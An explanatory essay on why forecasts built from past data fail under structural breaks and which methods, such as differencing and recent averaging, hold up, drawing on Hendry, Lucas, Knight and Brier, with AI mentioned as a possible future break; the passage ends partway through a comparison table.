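# Whether rational forecasting stays reliable when conditions change, and how to plan for advanced AI

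## What counts as a reliable forecast, and what makes an environment unstable?

Forecasting means stating in advance what will happen, or how likely it is. Most systematic forecasters collect past data, find a frequency, a trend or a relation between quantities, and project it forward. Nearly all their methods assume that the process that produced the past data will also produce future data. Wars, inventions, new laws and financial crises can change that process, and then methods that had worked for years suddenly fail. This problem is particularly important to people planning for advanced AI, because AI may change the economy and society their data come from.

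In March 2009 the econometrician David Hendry was teaching a course on forecasting at the Bank of Japan when news arrived that Japanese exports had fallen 40% in a year. According to the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at Oxford, the drop was completely unexpected and the bank's forecasts were badly wrong. Someone asked Hendry what his own methods would forecast for the next month, and he proposed another 40% fall. This horrified the audience, who expected exports to move back towards their usual level, but exports kept falling.

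The people in that room had good data and a sensible habit of expecting a more ordinary reading after an extreme one. A forecaster who does this will be right most of the time. Whether their reasoning was at fault depends on what we expect good reasoning to achieve.

### Valid, coherent, accurate

A prediction can be rational in the sense that the argument behind it is valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises. For example, this argument is valid: "Exports have always returned to their average; what has always happened will happen again; so exports will return to their average." But a valid argument with a false premise can have a false conclusion, and the premise that what has always happened will happen again can be false.

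Rationality can also mean having coherent probabilities, which are probabilities that obey the rules of probability (a person's chances for rain and for no rain add up to 100%, say). She updates them properly when she follows Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how many times more probable the evidence is under it than under its rival. Both standards concern how her beliefs fit with each other and with the evidence she has seen. In a variant of an example from the Oxford Martin School, a woman watches someone roll a die, unaware that a cheat has fitted a magnet that favours sixes. She gives three sixes in a row a chance of 1 in 216, which would be correct for a fair die but is too low for this one.

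Evidence can correct her, but only if she gave the magnet some probability at the start. Suppose a magnet would make a six come up half the time, and she initially put the chance that there was one at 1 in 1,000. Each six triples the odds of a magnet. After five sixes in a row she puts the chance at only about 20%, but after ten she puts it at 98%. If she had started at zero, she would have stayed there however many sixes she saw, and her beliefs would have been coherent at every step.

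The remaining sense of reliability is accuracy, which means that predictions match what happens. This is the sense that people who pay for forecasts care about. Validity and coherence don't guarantee accuracy without the further premise that the future will resemble the past, which neither can supply. David Hume made this point in 1739. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* calls the premise the Uniformity Principle and presents Hume's argument as a dilemma. Pure logic cannot prove the principle, since a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot support it either, since any argument from past experience to the future, including "it has always held so far", already assumes the principle.

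Philosophers still disagree about whether Hume's argument has an answer. Some reply that logic could at least show the conclusion to be probable. A forecaster can set this general doubt aside, because she only doubts whether the particular process she is forecasting has stayed the same. For example, people at the Bank of Japan needed to know whether the exports of early 2009 came from the same process as the exports of 2005. The process was different, but that was an ordinary question of fact, and they didn't need to settle whether nature is uniform to answer it.

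Economists have a technical notion, "rational expectations", that runs the senses together. An agent with rational expectations predicts the average of tomorrow's outcomes given everything she knows today. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, objects that an average needs a distribution to average over, and here the right one is tomorrow's. In symbols, her forecast should be

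$$\int y \, f_{T+1}(y \mid I_T)\, dy$$

where $I_T$ is the information she has at time $T$ and $f_{T+1}$ is the distribution that will hold one period later. What she can estimate from data is $f_T$. If the two are the same, no harm follows. If the mean has moved in between, her forecast is biased, however well she reasoned.

So the Bank of Japan's inference was valid, but one of its premises was false. The bank would not have been at fault for holding that premise in a quiet year, but its confidence seems harder to excuse in March 2009, six months after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

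### Scoring a forecast

A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was a good one. If a forecaster gives rain a 90% chance and it doesn't rain, the forecast may still have been good. With many forecasts, we can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen.

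The commonest single score comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could "play the system" by announcing whatever would score well in place of what they believed. In its modern form, the Brier score of a forecast is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. One averages over all the forecasts, and lower is better. Honesty pays under this rule: a forecaster who really believes 70% can expect an average of 0.21 if she says 70%, and 0.30 if she rounds up to certainty.

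Brier's illustration used ten forecasts of rain, which fell on three of the occasions. (He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2; the figures here are half of his.) The forecaster scored 0.095. Someone who couldn't tell one occasion from another, but knew that it would rain three times in ten, could have said 30% every time and scored 0.21. Using a long-run climate figure of 20% every time would have scored 0.22.

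That climate figure is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a class of similar cases. Base rates are the usual starting point for a forecast and benchmark for skill, since a forecaster who cannot beat them has added nothing. The forecaster has to judge which cases count as similar, because the data alone don't determine this.

Brier's example also shows that calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. The person who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated over those ten occasions but cannot distinguish the wet ones from the dry ones. Brier observed that useful forecasts tend to be close to 0% or 100%, and such forecasts score well only if they are right.

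A forecast can be reliable without being exact. In Monash University's *Forecasts are always wrong (but we need them anyway)*, the statistician Rob Hyndman says the skill lies in knowing how wrong a forecast can be, and with what probability. On that view, a method is reliable when its errors stay about as large as its users have reason to expect. Forecast failure occurs when errors are much larger than the method's past performance suggested.

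But scores are also past data. Suppose the climate changes and rain now falls on 60% of days. If the forecaster, who was perfectly calibrated for years, keeps saying 30%, she will average 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 averaged by someone who knows nothing and says 50% every day.

### Change that a forecaster can live with

When a quantity tends to rise or fall over time, forecasters often prefer trend extrapolation, which continues a pattern fitted to past data. If sales have grown 5% a year for ten years, the extrapolation for next year is another 5%. This method allows the level of sales to change, but like a base rate, it still depends on something staying constant, in this case the rate of growth.

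Statisticians call a process stationary if its probability distribution does not change over time. In practice, people often use a weaker condition, which requires only that the mean and the variance (the spread around the mean) stay constant and that the relation between two observations depends only on how far apart they are in time (Castle and Hendry, 2019, *Modelling our Changing World*). Any stretch of such a series looks much like any other, so the dates hardly matter. Castle and Hendry point out that in most social and economic data, it matters a lot whether the year was 1914, 1929 or 2008.

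Some non-stationary processes can still be forecast. Suppose you toss a fair coin repeatedly and keep a running total, adding one for heads and subtracting one for tails. The total is not stationary, because its possible values spread out with every toss, but the rule that generates it never changes. A forecaster who knows the rule can work out exactly how unsure to be about the total a hundred tosses from now (the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, will be 10). The textbook chapter *What can be forecast?* says that forecasters rarely assume an unchanging environment, but do assume that the way it changes will continue. For example, they assume that a volatile market will stay volatile and that an economy with booms and busts will go on having them.

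Forecasts suffer when the process that generates the data changes, so that relations found in past data no longer hold. This is called structural change, or a structural break. In one type, a location shift, the average level or growth rate of a quantity moves to a new value. For example, British birth rates dropped after the contraceptive pill came in, and British coal output fell from about 250 million tons a year to almost nothing. For forecasting, an environment is unstable when such changes are frequent or large, not merely when a lot is happening.

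### Bad luck, very bad luck and a different game

Hendry distinguishes three kinds of unpredictability, and the die serves for all of them.

*Intrinsic unpredictability* is the chance variation in a known distribution. We can work out the odds for a fair die without being able to predict the next roll. Three sixes in a row should turn up about once in 216 tries, and a person who loses money when they do has been unlucky.

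*Instance unpredictability* concerns rare, extreme draws, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls "black swans". Ten sixes in a row have a chance of about 1 in 60 million, but with enough people rolling dice it will happen to someone. The odds for dice are known exactly, but Hendry has in mind mainly "fat-tailed" distributions, in which extreme values are much more common than under the familiar bell curve. Share prices behave this way. In *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, Makridakis and Taleb (2009) used each day's Dow Jones index as the forecast for the next day, from 1900 to 2007. Errors of more than four standard deviations occurred 184 times in 29,339 trading days, whereas a bell curve would have produced perhaps two.

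*Extrinsic unpredictability* is an unforeseen change in the distribution itself, like the one the magnet caused in the earlier example. The player correctly worked out the odds for the game she thought she was playing, but the magnet had changed them.

An extreme draw and a location shift (a change in the mean) can look identical at first, since each begins with one shocking number, but the outcomes that follow differ. Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, show that under almost any fixed distribution, two independent draws in a row that each lie ten standard deviations from the mean have a probability below 1 in 10,000. Extreme draws should therefore rarely occur in succession. After a location shift they seem to, because ordinary outcomes now cluster around a new mean that the forecaster doesn't know about. During the financial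 crisis, investment managers complained of one many-sigma event after another, which Hendry attributes to their still measuring from the old mean.

The classification is harder to apply cleanly in practice. Nobody observes the true distribution of share prices, and extreme draws are too rare for anyone to estimate its tails well. The label also depends on the quantity measured. A one-day crash that never reverses is a single extreme draw in daily price changes but a lasting shift in the price level.

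### When nobody knows the odds

An older distinction cuts across this one. The economist Frank Knight proposed, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), to keep the word "risk" for uncertainty that one can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind one cannot. Insurance shows the difference. An insurer has no idea whose house will burn down, but across a large pool of houses it knows fairly well how many will. An entrepreneur with an untried product has no such pool. Intrinsic unpredictability is risk in Knight's sense, and so are extreme draws so long as someone knows the distribution; an unforeseen shift falls on the side of uncertainty. (What exactly Knight meant is still in dispute, as Townsend notes.)

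A Bayesian can put a number on anything, but when the record doesn't support one number over another, two careful people can assign 5% and 50% to the same event without either making a mistake that the other could point to. The underlying difficulty, according to Makridakis and Taleb, is that outside games and other artificial set-ups, probability is not observable, and it is quite uncertain which probability model applies.

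Deep uncertainty is a broader term that covers situations in which the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. For example, a town may be deciding whether to build a sea wall when its engineers favour rival models of the coast, nobody knows which model deserves more weight, and residents disagree about what the beach is worth. Better data might narrow the disagreement over the models but would do little to resolve the one over the beach's value.

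### Unstable in what, and over how long?

Whether an environment is stable depends on the time span considered. Castle and Hendry call the solar system "almost stationary" but note that it may not be over very long time spans. In 2009, Makridakis and Taleb could give the time of sunrise in Greece on a day in 2013 to the minute.

Human affairs vary more in how predictable they are. SAS's *Hyndman's 5 Conditions for Easy Forecasting* (2021) lists five conditions that make something easy to forecast: the forecaster understands what drives it, there is plenty of data, the forecast doesn't affect it, the future is similar to the past, and little of the variation is unexplained. Electricity demand fits these conditions well, while exchange rates fit them poorly despite abundant data, partly because traders act on published forecasts and so move the rates.

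Forecasts also tend to be less accurate at longer horizons. Makridakis and Taleb report results for 4,004 series, mostly from economics and business, used in two large forecasting competitions. The crudest method, which repeats the latest value, had an average error of 11.7% one period ahead, 18.9% at six periods and 24.6% at eighteen. Some of that growth would occur even if the process never changed, as with the wandering coin total. But a longer horizon leaves more time for the process to change. If a structural change has a 5% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one is 40% over ten years and nearly 80% over thirty.

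Finally, the same subject can be stable in one quantity and unstable in another. Over the centuries, the average age at death in Western countries has risen from about 40 to about 80, so a forecaster who relied on its long-run average would have been badly wrong. But Hendry and Mizon find that the rate of increase has been remarkably constant since around 1860, at about two days per week, apart from the First World War and the influenza epidemic that followed. A forecaster who extrapolated that rate would have done well for a century and a half. More recently, Castle and Hendry note, improvement in the United States has suddenly slowed.

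## Why does sound reasoning from past data fail when the structure changes?

Forecasting from the averages in past data has a sound mathematical basis. As long as the process stays the same, a forecaster who predicts the average outcome, given what she knows, makes errors that cancel out in the long run. No other forecast based on the same information has a smaller squared error on average. The economists Michael Clements, David Hendry and Grayham Mizon showed how much this result depends on the process staying the same. When the process shifts without warning, a forecaster who has reasoned correctly can be less accurate than someone following a crude rule.

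### What the theory promises

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict next year's economic growth, $y$, from her information, $I$. Statisticians call the average value of $y$ given $I$ its conditional expectation; write it as $m$. If she announces some other number $g$, her expected squared error is

$$E[(y-g)^2 \mid I] = \mathrm{Var}(y \mid I) + (m-g)^2$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(y \mid I)$ is noise she cannot remove with the information she has, and $(m-g)^2$ is zero only when $g = m$. So her best forecast is $m$, and since $m$ is the average of $y$, her errors average zero.

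The forecaster doesn't need to know everything that affects growth to be right on average. Suppose growth depends on exports and the harvest, but she only has data on exports. She will forecast too high before bad harvests and too low before good ones, but these errors cancel out because her data on average growth already reflect the average harvest. Hendry proves the general case. What can't be predicted from the full information can't be predicted from part of it either, so a forecaster with partial information makes larger errors, but not biased ones. Even a model with the wrong variables can give unbiased forecasts.

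### Where the proof breaks

The $E$ in the proof is an average over a probability distribution, and the usual notation leaves out which one. Hendry and Mizon (2010), in *On the Mathematical Basis of Inter-temporal Optimization*, put dates on it. As before, $f_T$ is the distribution that holds when she makes her forecast and $f_{T+1}$ the one that holds when the outcome arrives. She can only study $f_T$, so she announces its mean, $m_T$. Averaged over $f_T$, her error is zero, as the theorem promises. But the outcome comes from $f_{T+1}$, so the error she will actually make, on average, is

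$$E_{T+1}[\,y - m_T \mid I_T\,] = \int y \,\big[f_{T+1}(y \mid I_T) - f_T(y \mid I_T)\big]\, dy$$

So her average error equals the distance the mean has moved. To avoid it, she would have had to use $f_{T+1}$, which Hendry remarks would require a crystal ball.

The theorem is still true. Hendry compares it to the rule that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, which holds on a flat surface but not on a globe.

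### A fall in average growth

Suppose growth has averaged 2.5% a year for decades, with year-to-year noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 1$ point and no other pattern. A forecaster who knows this process forecasts 2.5% every year. Her errors average zero, and her mean squared error is $\sigma^2 = 1$.

Then, without warning, the average falls to −1%. Write $\delta$ for the shift, here −3.5 points. Each year's error is now the shift plus the usual noise, so her average error is −3.5 points and her mean squared error is

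$$\sigma^2 + \delta^2 = 1 + 12.25 = 13.25$$

She will keep making errors of this size every year until she revises her model. Her stated uncertainty is also wrong. She would have given growth a 95% chance of falling between about 0.5% and 4.5%, but it now falls there about 6% of the time.

Beating her forecast now takes little skill. Hendry and Mizon show that adjusting it by a fixed amount improves it whenever the adjustment is in the right direction and less than twice the shift. Here that means any forecast between 2.5% and −4.5% does better than hers. One example is a pessimist who has always said 0.5% for no good reason. In the good years his mean squared error was 5 against her 1, but now it is 3.25 against her 13.25. Someone who just repeats last year's figure would have a mean squared error of 2 once the first bad year was over.

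She should notice a shift this large soon, because extreme draws rarely come in succession. Smaller changes are harder to see. Hendry and Mizon give the example of growth rising from 0.5% to 1% a quarter. Living standards would then double in 18 years instead of 36, but half a point is small compared with the usual variation in quarterly data.

Once she suspects a change, she still has to work out what changed and by how much, and the process may shift again while she is learning. In simulations published on VoxEU, an economics website, very different combinations of changes in a small artificial economy produced almost the same V-shaped fall and recovery, so the first few data points revealed little about what had changed.

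### Forecasting your own forecasts

People who plan several years ahead also need some idea of what they will expect later. A factory owner who can postpone an investment, for example, wants to know how sales are likely to look to her next year. Economists handle this with the law of iterated expectations:

$$E\big[\,E[y \mid I_{T+1}] \;\big|\; I_T\,\big] = E[y \mid I_T]$$

Your forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts you might make tomorrow. This is hard to deny in a stable world, because if you expect to raise your forecast tomorrow, you should raise it now.

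The proof multiplies the probability of each thing she might learn tomorrow by the probability of each outcome given what she has learned. The product is the joint probability of the two, and adding up over everything she might learn gives today's forecast. But if the distribution shifts overnight, the probabilities of what she might learn come from the old distribution and the probabilities of the outcomes come from the new one, so their product is no longer the joint distribution that the proof requires.

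VoxEU illustrates this with a coin. Today you expect a 50% chance of heads tomorrow, and you expect to keep thinking so. If someone then swaps the coin for one that lands heads 60% of the time, and you find out, your estimate becomes 60%, which you could not have reached by averaging today's beliefs. In the growth example, the forecaster's revisions should average zero, but she revises by −3.5 points when she learns of the shift.

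Hendry and Mizon add that the law still holds if every expectation in it uses the same distribution. People therefore cannot use it to plan across a shift that they don't foresee. This matters for the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models that many central banks use. The households and firms in these models plan over many periods, and economists rely on the law to solve for those plans. Hendry and Mizon conclude that the derivations are invalid if distributions shift unexpectedly. Central bankers need the models most in a crisis, and the VoxEU article compares them to a fire station that burns down whenever a fire breaks out. One could still defend the models as approximations for quiet periods, when central bankers need them less.

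### A wrong model is usually not the culprit

The theory gives no reason to expect the worst forecast failures to come from the worst models. For example, the forecaster who has no data on harvests might have a mean squared error of 2 instead of 1 as a result. Her error was also 2 in the past data, and it will stay at 2 if nothing changes. Her forecasts are worse than they could be, but she and her clients know how wrong they tend to be, so this isn't a forecast failure in the sense used here.

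In *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, Hendry (2000) splits the forecast error of a standard model into eight parts, including changes in the process, wrong specification, imprecise estimates, faulty starting data and noise that builds up over time. If the model fits the past well and starts from accurate data, seven of these parts average out to about zero, and only a change in the long-run mean causes systematic failure.

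A wrong model can still make forecasts more vulnerable to shifts. If harvests become permanently worse, a forecaster who left them out of her model will overestimate growth every year, whereas one who tracked them would have adjusted. If she includes a variable that has no real effect on growth, and the average of that variable shifts, her forecasts will also change even though growth hasn't.

Relations between quantities can also change a great deal without biasing forecasts. Suppose growth falls by half a point for each point that interest rates are above their average, and then the relation flips, so that growth rises by half a point. A forecaster who still uses the old relation will forecast growth a point too low when rates are a point above average and a point too high when they are a point below. Since rates are above average about as much as they are below it, the errors cancel. But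 if rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, her mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.

A change like this is also hard to detect. Hendry simulated a two-variable economy for 120 periods and halfway through reversed the sign of three of the four coefficients that link one period to the next. The averages stayed the same. In 1,000 runs, standard tests for a break detected the change less than a quarter of the time, even when Hendry applied them at the point where the change occurred. Yet the effects of a shock to this economy had mostly changed sign, so a government that relied on the fitted model would have been misled. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that a model has the causes right.

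### Models that keep predicting a recovery

Most economic forecasting models have a long-run average or balance built in, and they predict that the economy will move back towards it. Econometricians call these equilibrium-correction models, and Hendry counts both simple autoregressions (which predict a quantity from its own recent values) and DSGE models among them. They work well while the equilibrium stays the same, but when it shifts, they keep predicting a return to the old one.

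To see how this happens, let growth have some momentum, so that on average half of any gap from the norm survives into the next year. The forecaster's rule is

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = 2.5 + 0.5\,(y_t - 2.5)$$

If growth comes in at −1%, she will forecast about 0.8% for next year, 1.6% for the year after and 2.1% for the year after that. If the norm is still 2.5%, this is exactly right. But if the norm has dropped to −1%, growth will stay near −1%, and next year she will again forecast a recovery toward 2.5%, starting from the latest figure. Each year, her forecast for the year ahead will be 1.75 points too high on average.

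Hendry shows this pattern in forecasts of US output from a simple autoregression, up to eight quarters ahead, between 2000 and 2011. During the Great Recession, the forecasts showed output rising while it was falling sharply. The Bank of England's model forecasts were wrong in the same way. The Bank of Japan officials who expected exports to recover in 2009 reasoned the same way without a model.

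Forecast errors last longer for some quantities than for others. If growth eventually returns to its old rate, forecasts of growth will become accurate again without any change to the model. But forecasts of the level of output will stay wrong until someone re-estimates the model or corrects it by hand, because the output lost in the recession has not been recovered.

### When a policy changes the relation it relies on

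The shifts so far have come from outside, but the people who use a model can also cause one. In the early 1970s economists fitted large systems of equations to past data and used them to simulate policies that no government had yet tried. The economist Robert Lucas accepted in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these models forecast well in the short term, but argued that such simulations could "provide no useful information" about the effects of a new policy. The fitted equations summarise people's decisions, which depend on their expectations, and those expectations depend on the policy in force. If the policy changes, the equations can change too. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

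His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for output to be higher and unemployment lower when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, each supplier sees the price of his own product but not the general level of prices. When his price rises more than he expected, he can't tell whether demand for his product has grown or all prices have gone up, so he guesses that it is a bit of both and produces more. In simplified form,

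$$\text{output} = \text{trend} + b\,(\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

Suppose inflation has averaged 2% and $b$ is 0.5. In a year when inflation happens to reach 4%, output will be 1% above trend. An economist who plots many such years will find a stable relation between inflation and output, and it will seem that the government could keep output 1% above trend by keeping inflation at 4%. But once suppliers expect 4%, the term in brackets averages zero and output returns to trend.

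Lucas also tried to estimate how large such errors could be, using the example of an investment tax credit, which lowers the cost of new equipment. Existing estimates of its effect assumed that firms took any credit to be permanent. But the US government used the credit to stimulate investment in slumps, and a firm that expects a credit to end soon has an extra reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit that is absent for five years on average and then present for one would have about 4.5 times the estimated effect, though he expected the figure to be somewhat smaller if firms adjust slowly. Because the actual credit was new in 1962, he thought it would be difficult or even impossible to work out what firms had expected.

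Hendry doubts that any of this explains failed forecasts. In his 2000 paper, he argues that forecasts fail because averages shift, whereas Lucas worried about changes in how people respond, which can have little effect on forecast errors. He also cites a review by Ericsson and Irons that found little evidence that the critique applies in practice. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Hendry's own simulation shows that tests easily miss changes of this kind. The two accounts also overlap more than he suggests. When suppliers come to expect 4% inflation, average output at any given inflation rate falls by 1%, which is a location shift in the fitted relation.

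His argument is useful for judging a model after a forecast fails. A war may cut average growth by several points without changing how growth responds to interest rates. A model that did not predict the war would have forecast growth badly but could still be useful for setting interest rates.

### Can a forecaster allow for breaks in advance?

These results concern shifts that the forecaster did not anticipate. A Bayesian might reply that the forecaster should have assigned a probability to a break and averaged over it like any other uncertainty.

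Suppose she gives a 5% chance each year that average growth will drop from 2.5% to −1% and stay there. Her forecast becomes 2.3%, with a slightly wider range. If 5% is the right figure, the theorem applies again, because her distribution now includes the break. She still can't tell which year the break will come, so she will miss by 3.3 points on average in that year, but she will adjust faster afterward. Growth of −1% is about 460 times more probable if the break has happened than if it hasn't, so one such year raises her probability of a break from 5% to 96% and lowers her next forecast to −0.9%.

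In quiet years her forecasts are slightly low, at 2.3% when growth averages 2.5%. Anyone who checked her record over a long quiet stretch would find the same bias every year and might call her irrational. Hajdini and Kurmann (2025) proved a related result for inflation that switches between recurring regimes with known probabilities. In their model, as Morten Tabor reports in *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, fully rational forecasters make errors that don't average zero and that were predictable from information they had.

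The reply works well for breaks that resemble earlier ones, and Hendry gives two examples from his own research. In 1978 he and three colleagues adjusted a model of British consumer spending to allow for past changes in purchase tax, and the same adjustments later predicted the effects of value-added tax, including its doubling in 1979. In another study, the shift in people's demand for money during the First World War matched the shift needed for the Second.

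But, as with the magnet and the die, evidence can only help with possibilities she gave some probability at the start. If she has only considered a fall and average growth rises to 6%, she will keep forecasting 2.3%. She can fix this by spreading her probability over many possible new averages, as a careful Bayesian would, but that still covers only breaks in average growth. If the economy comes to depend on something that appears nowhere in her data, she has no hypothesis to assign a probability to. She could reserve 2% for "something else", but she still wouldn't know what to forecast if it happened.

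She can learn the probabilities of future averages from past breaks if each new average is a random draw from one fixed distribution. Tabor makes this point in *Rational Expectations Under Knightian Uncertainty — Part 2* and concludes that change of this kind is foreseeable, in the sense that one can give it correct probabilities. But she is then relying on the process that produces the breaks to stay stable. That may be a better assumption than stable growth, but breaks are rare, so she will have few cases to check it against.

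Lucas discussed a milder version of the reply, in which a model's coefficients drift at random, a little each period. A forecaster who allows for this drift can do well in the short term, but her uncertainty grows without limit the further ahead she forecasts, as it would for the running total of a series of coin tosses.

### Rational people who expect surprises

In another reply, the economist Roman Frydman and his co-authors argue that rational people already know the structure of the economy will change in ways they can't foresee. They criticise the rational expectations hypothesis, John Muth's 1961 proposal that economists treat people as rational by assuming they expect whatever the economist's own model predicts. In *Change and Rationality in Macroeconomics and Finance Theory*, Frydman and Goldberg (2015) object that the standard models exclude any change that people could not fully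 anticipate with a probabilistic or other quantitative rule. Such models describe rational behaviour only in a world where people already know when and how they might change their minds.

Frydman and Tabor (2022), in *Muth's Hypothesis Under Knightian Uncertainty*, propose an alternative that they call the Knight-Muth hypothesis. It keeps Muth's idea that people's expectations should be consistent with the model, but the model now has to contain change that nobody can foresee. Tabor's explanation uses a standard equation for inflation:

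$$\pi_t = \beta F_t(\pi_{t+1}) + \kappa_t x_t$$

Here $\pi_t$ is inflation, $F_t(\pi_{t+1})$ is what people expect inflation to be next period, $\beta$ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and $x_t$ is the gap between the economy's output and its normal level. $\kappa_t$ measures how strongly a boom raises inflation. In a standard model it is constant. Frydman and Tabor let it jump occasionally to a value it has never had before, at times nobody can work out, but always within a fixed positive range.

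Since nobody can know the next value of $\kappa$, people use their own guesses from the same range. Someone who guesses 0.4 will expect twice as much inflation from a given boom as someone who guesses 0.2. In *Rational Expectations Under Knightian Uncertainty — Part 3*, Tabor explains that both forecasts count as rational because each has the form the model implies and lies within the set of outcomes it allows. If $\kappa$ never changes, the theory reduces to the standard one.

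The hypothesis implies that rational people will make systematic errors, and that the pattern of these errors will change over time. Tabor tests this in his post on professional forecasters, using US inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2021. Earlier researchers had found that when forecasters revised their forecasts upwards, inflation tended to come in higher still, as though the forecasters habitually adjusted too little. Tabor finds that this depends on the period. In the 1970s, each point of upward revision was associated with a further 1.1 points of error, while from 1980 to 2019 the figure was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

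These figures are suggestive, but the estimate for the 1970s is imprecise (its standard error is 0.6), and the difference between the two periods narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Tabor's stronger evidence comes from a method that searches the data for breaks. It places the significant positive relation almost entirely between 1972 and early 1974, which makes a fixed human bias a poor explanation. But the changes may still have been foreseeable in probabilistic terms, since forecasters who expected inflation to switch between known regimes could also make errors that vary by period.

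Even if the hypothesis is right, it gives more reason to think the forecasters are rational than to trust their forecasts. Anyone whose guess falls in the permitted range counts as rational, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one guess in that range to another. The theory also requires the range to stay fixed, so it still depends on something staying constant.

In *Rational Expectations Under Knightian Uncertainty — Part 1*, Tabor counts AI among the unforeseeable changes. He argues that it is moving the economy to a structure nobody has observed, so nobody can objectively know its effects in advance, even as probabilities. He accepts that people can predict those effects, perhaps with elaborate statistics, but he regards the predictions as guesses. He seems right about what anyone can prove beforehand. Some guesses are still better than others, though, and scoring them afterwards can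 show who has been making the better ones.

### How much is lost

Hendry and Mizon proved that the conditional expectation need not be the best forecast after an unforeseen shift. This does not show that forecasting is useless. The conditional expectation is still the best forecast between shifts, so the loss of accuracy depends on how often shifts occur and how quickly the forecaster adjusts to them.

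Suppose the growth forecaster faces one shift of 3.5 points in twenty years and takes two years to revise her model. Her mean squared error is 1 in eighteen of those years and 13.25 in the other two, which averages 2.2. This is more than double what she promised, but her typical error is still only about 1.5 points. She also does better than someone who repeats last year's figure, whose mean squared error would be 2.6. If a shift came every four years, hers would be 7.1 and the other person's would be 5.1. The better method therefore depends on how often the process shifts, which a forecaster can't derive from the theorems.

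## Which forecasting methods hold up best in unstable conditions?

Most methods for unstable conditions build on the crude rule of repeating the last value. They help a forecaster recover soon after a shift, but they make her errors larger in stable years, and she can't use any of them to predict a shift.

### Insurance against a shift

Suppose a quantity varies around its average with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each year's variation is independent of the last. After the average shifts by $\delta$, someone who keeps forecasting the old average has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2 + \delta^2$. Someone who repeats the last value makes a different kind of error. Once the first value after the shift is in, both the forecast and the outcome come from the new distribution, so the shift cancels and only the noise in the two years remains:

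$$E[(y_{t+1} - y_t)^2] = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$$

Repeating the last value is therefore better when the shift is larger than one standard deviation ($2\sigma^2 < \sigma^2 + \delta^2$). If nothing shifts, its mean squared error is twice that of the average. In the year of the shift, both forecasts are off by $\delta$, but repeating the last value also adds the noise in last year's figure. In the growth example, its mean squared error that year is 14.25, against 13.25 for the old average.

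The last-value rule thus works like an insurance policy. The premium is an extra $\sigma^2$ every year, and the benefit is $\delta^2$ in each later year in which the forecaster would still have been using the old average. Suppose shifts of size $\delta$ come every $N$ years and she would take $k$ years to revise her average correctly. The policy pays if

$$N < (k-1)\,\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2}$$

With a shift of 3.5 points, noise of 1 point and a forecaster who takes two years to revise, the method is worth using if shifts come more often than about once every 12 years. If she would take five years, it is worth using even if they come only once every 48 years. If she would revise correctly after a single bad year, she doesn't need it.

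When conditions are stable, repeating the last value adds less error for quantities that change slowly. If the correlation between one value and the next is $\rho$, this method has a mean squared error of $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for forecasting the average, so it is more accurate than the average when the correlation is above 0.5.

### The main devices

The simplest repair to an existing model is to add its latest error to the next forecast. Take the rule that kept predicting a recovery towards 2.5% growth after the norm had fallen. Adding its latest error gives

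$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = 2.5 + 0.5\,(y_t - 2.5) + \big[\,y_t - 2.5 - 0.5\,(y_{t-1} - 2.5)\,\big] = y_t + 0.5\,(y_t - y_{t-1})$$

The outdated 2.5 has cancelled out, so it no longer affects the forecast. The forecaster could have reached the same formula by differencing, or turning a model of levels into a model of changes. The formula also adds the random part of last year's error to this year's forecast, which doubles her mean squared error in quiet years. The correction can also make the forecast worse because a single surprising figure may be a mistake that the statistical office will later revise. She should carry the figure forward only if it is the start of a shift.

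British data from the Great Recession show both the benefit and the cost of differencing. A standard model of growth, inflation and interest rates produced some of the worst forecasts of quarterly output growth between 2008 and mid-2011, but differencing it, with the same estimated coefficients, made its forecasts among the best. Unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8% while output fell by 6%, and standard models forecast it well. Differencing those models brought no benefit and made the 2010 unemployment forecasts worse.

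A forecaster can also estimate her average from recent data only. When conditions are stable, an average of the last four years has a mean squared error of $1.25\sigma^2$. Its excess error is much smaller than the last-value rule's, but it takes four years after a break to clear out the old data. Ideally, she would average only the data since the break, but she may not know when the break happened. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) explains that only the observations around a break carry information about its date, so a longer record does not help to date it precisely. Large breaks are easier to date than small ones.

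Exponential smoothing avoids a sharp cut-off by giving older data steadily less weight. After each outcome, the forecaster moves her forecast part of the way towards it:

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = \hat{y}_t + \alpha\,(y_t - \hat{y}_t)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the last-value rule, and with $\alpha = 0$ she never learns anything.

Finally, she can average several forecasts. The squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, and it is much smaller when they err in different directions. Averaging helps little if every model contains the same outdated norm. In the British comparison, the pooled forecast never came first or second.

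The table gives the mean squared error of each approach in the growth example, with noise of 1 point and a shift of 3.5 points.

| Method | No shift | Year of the shift | Next year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old average | 1.00 | 13.25 | 13.25 | 13.25 |
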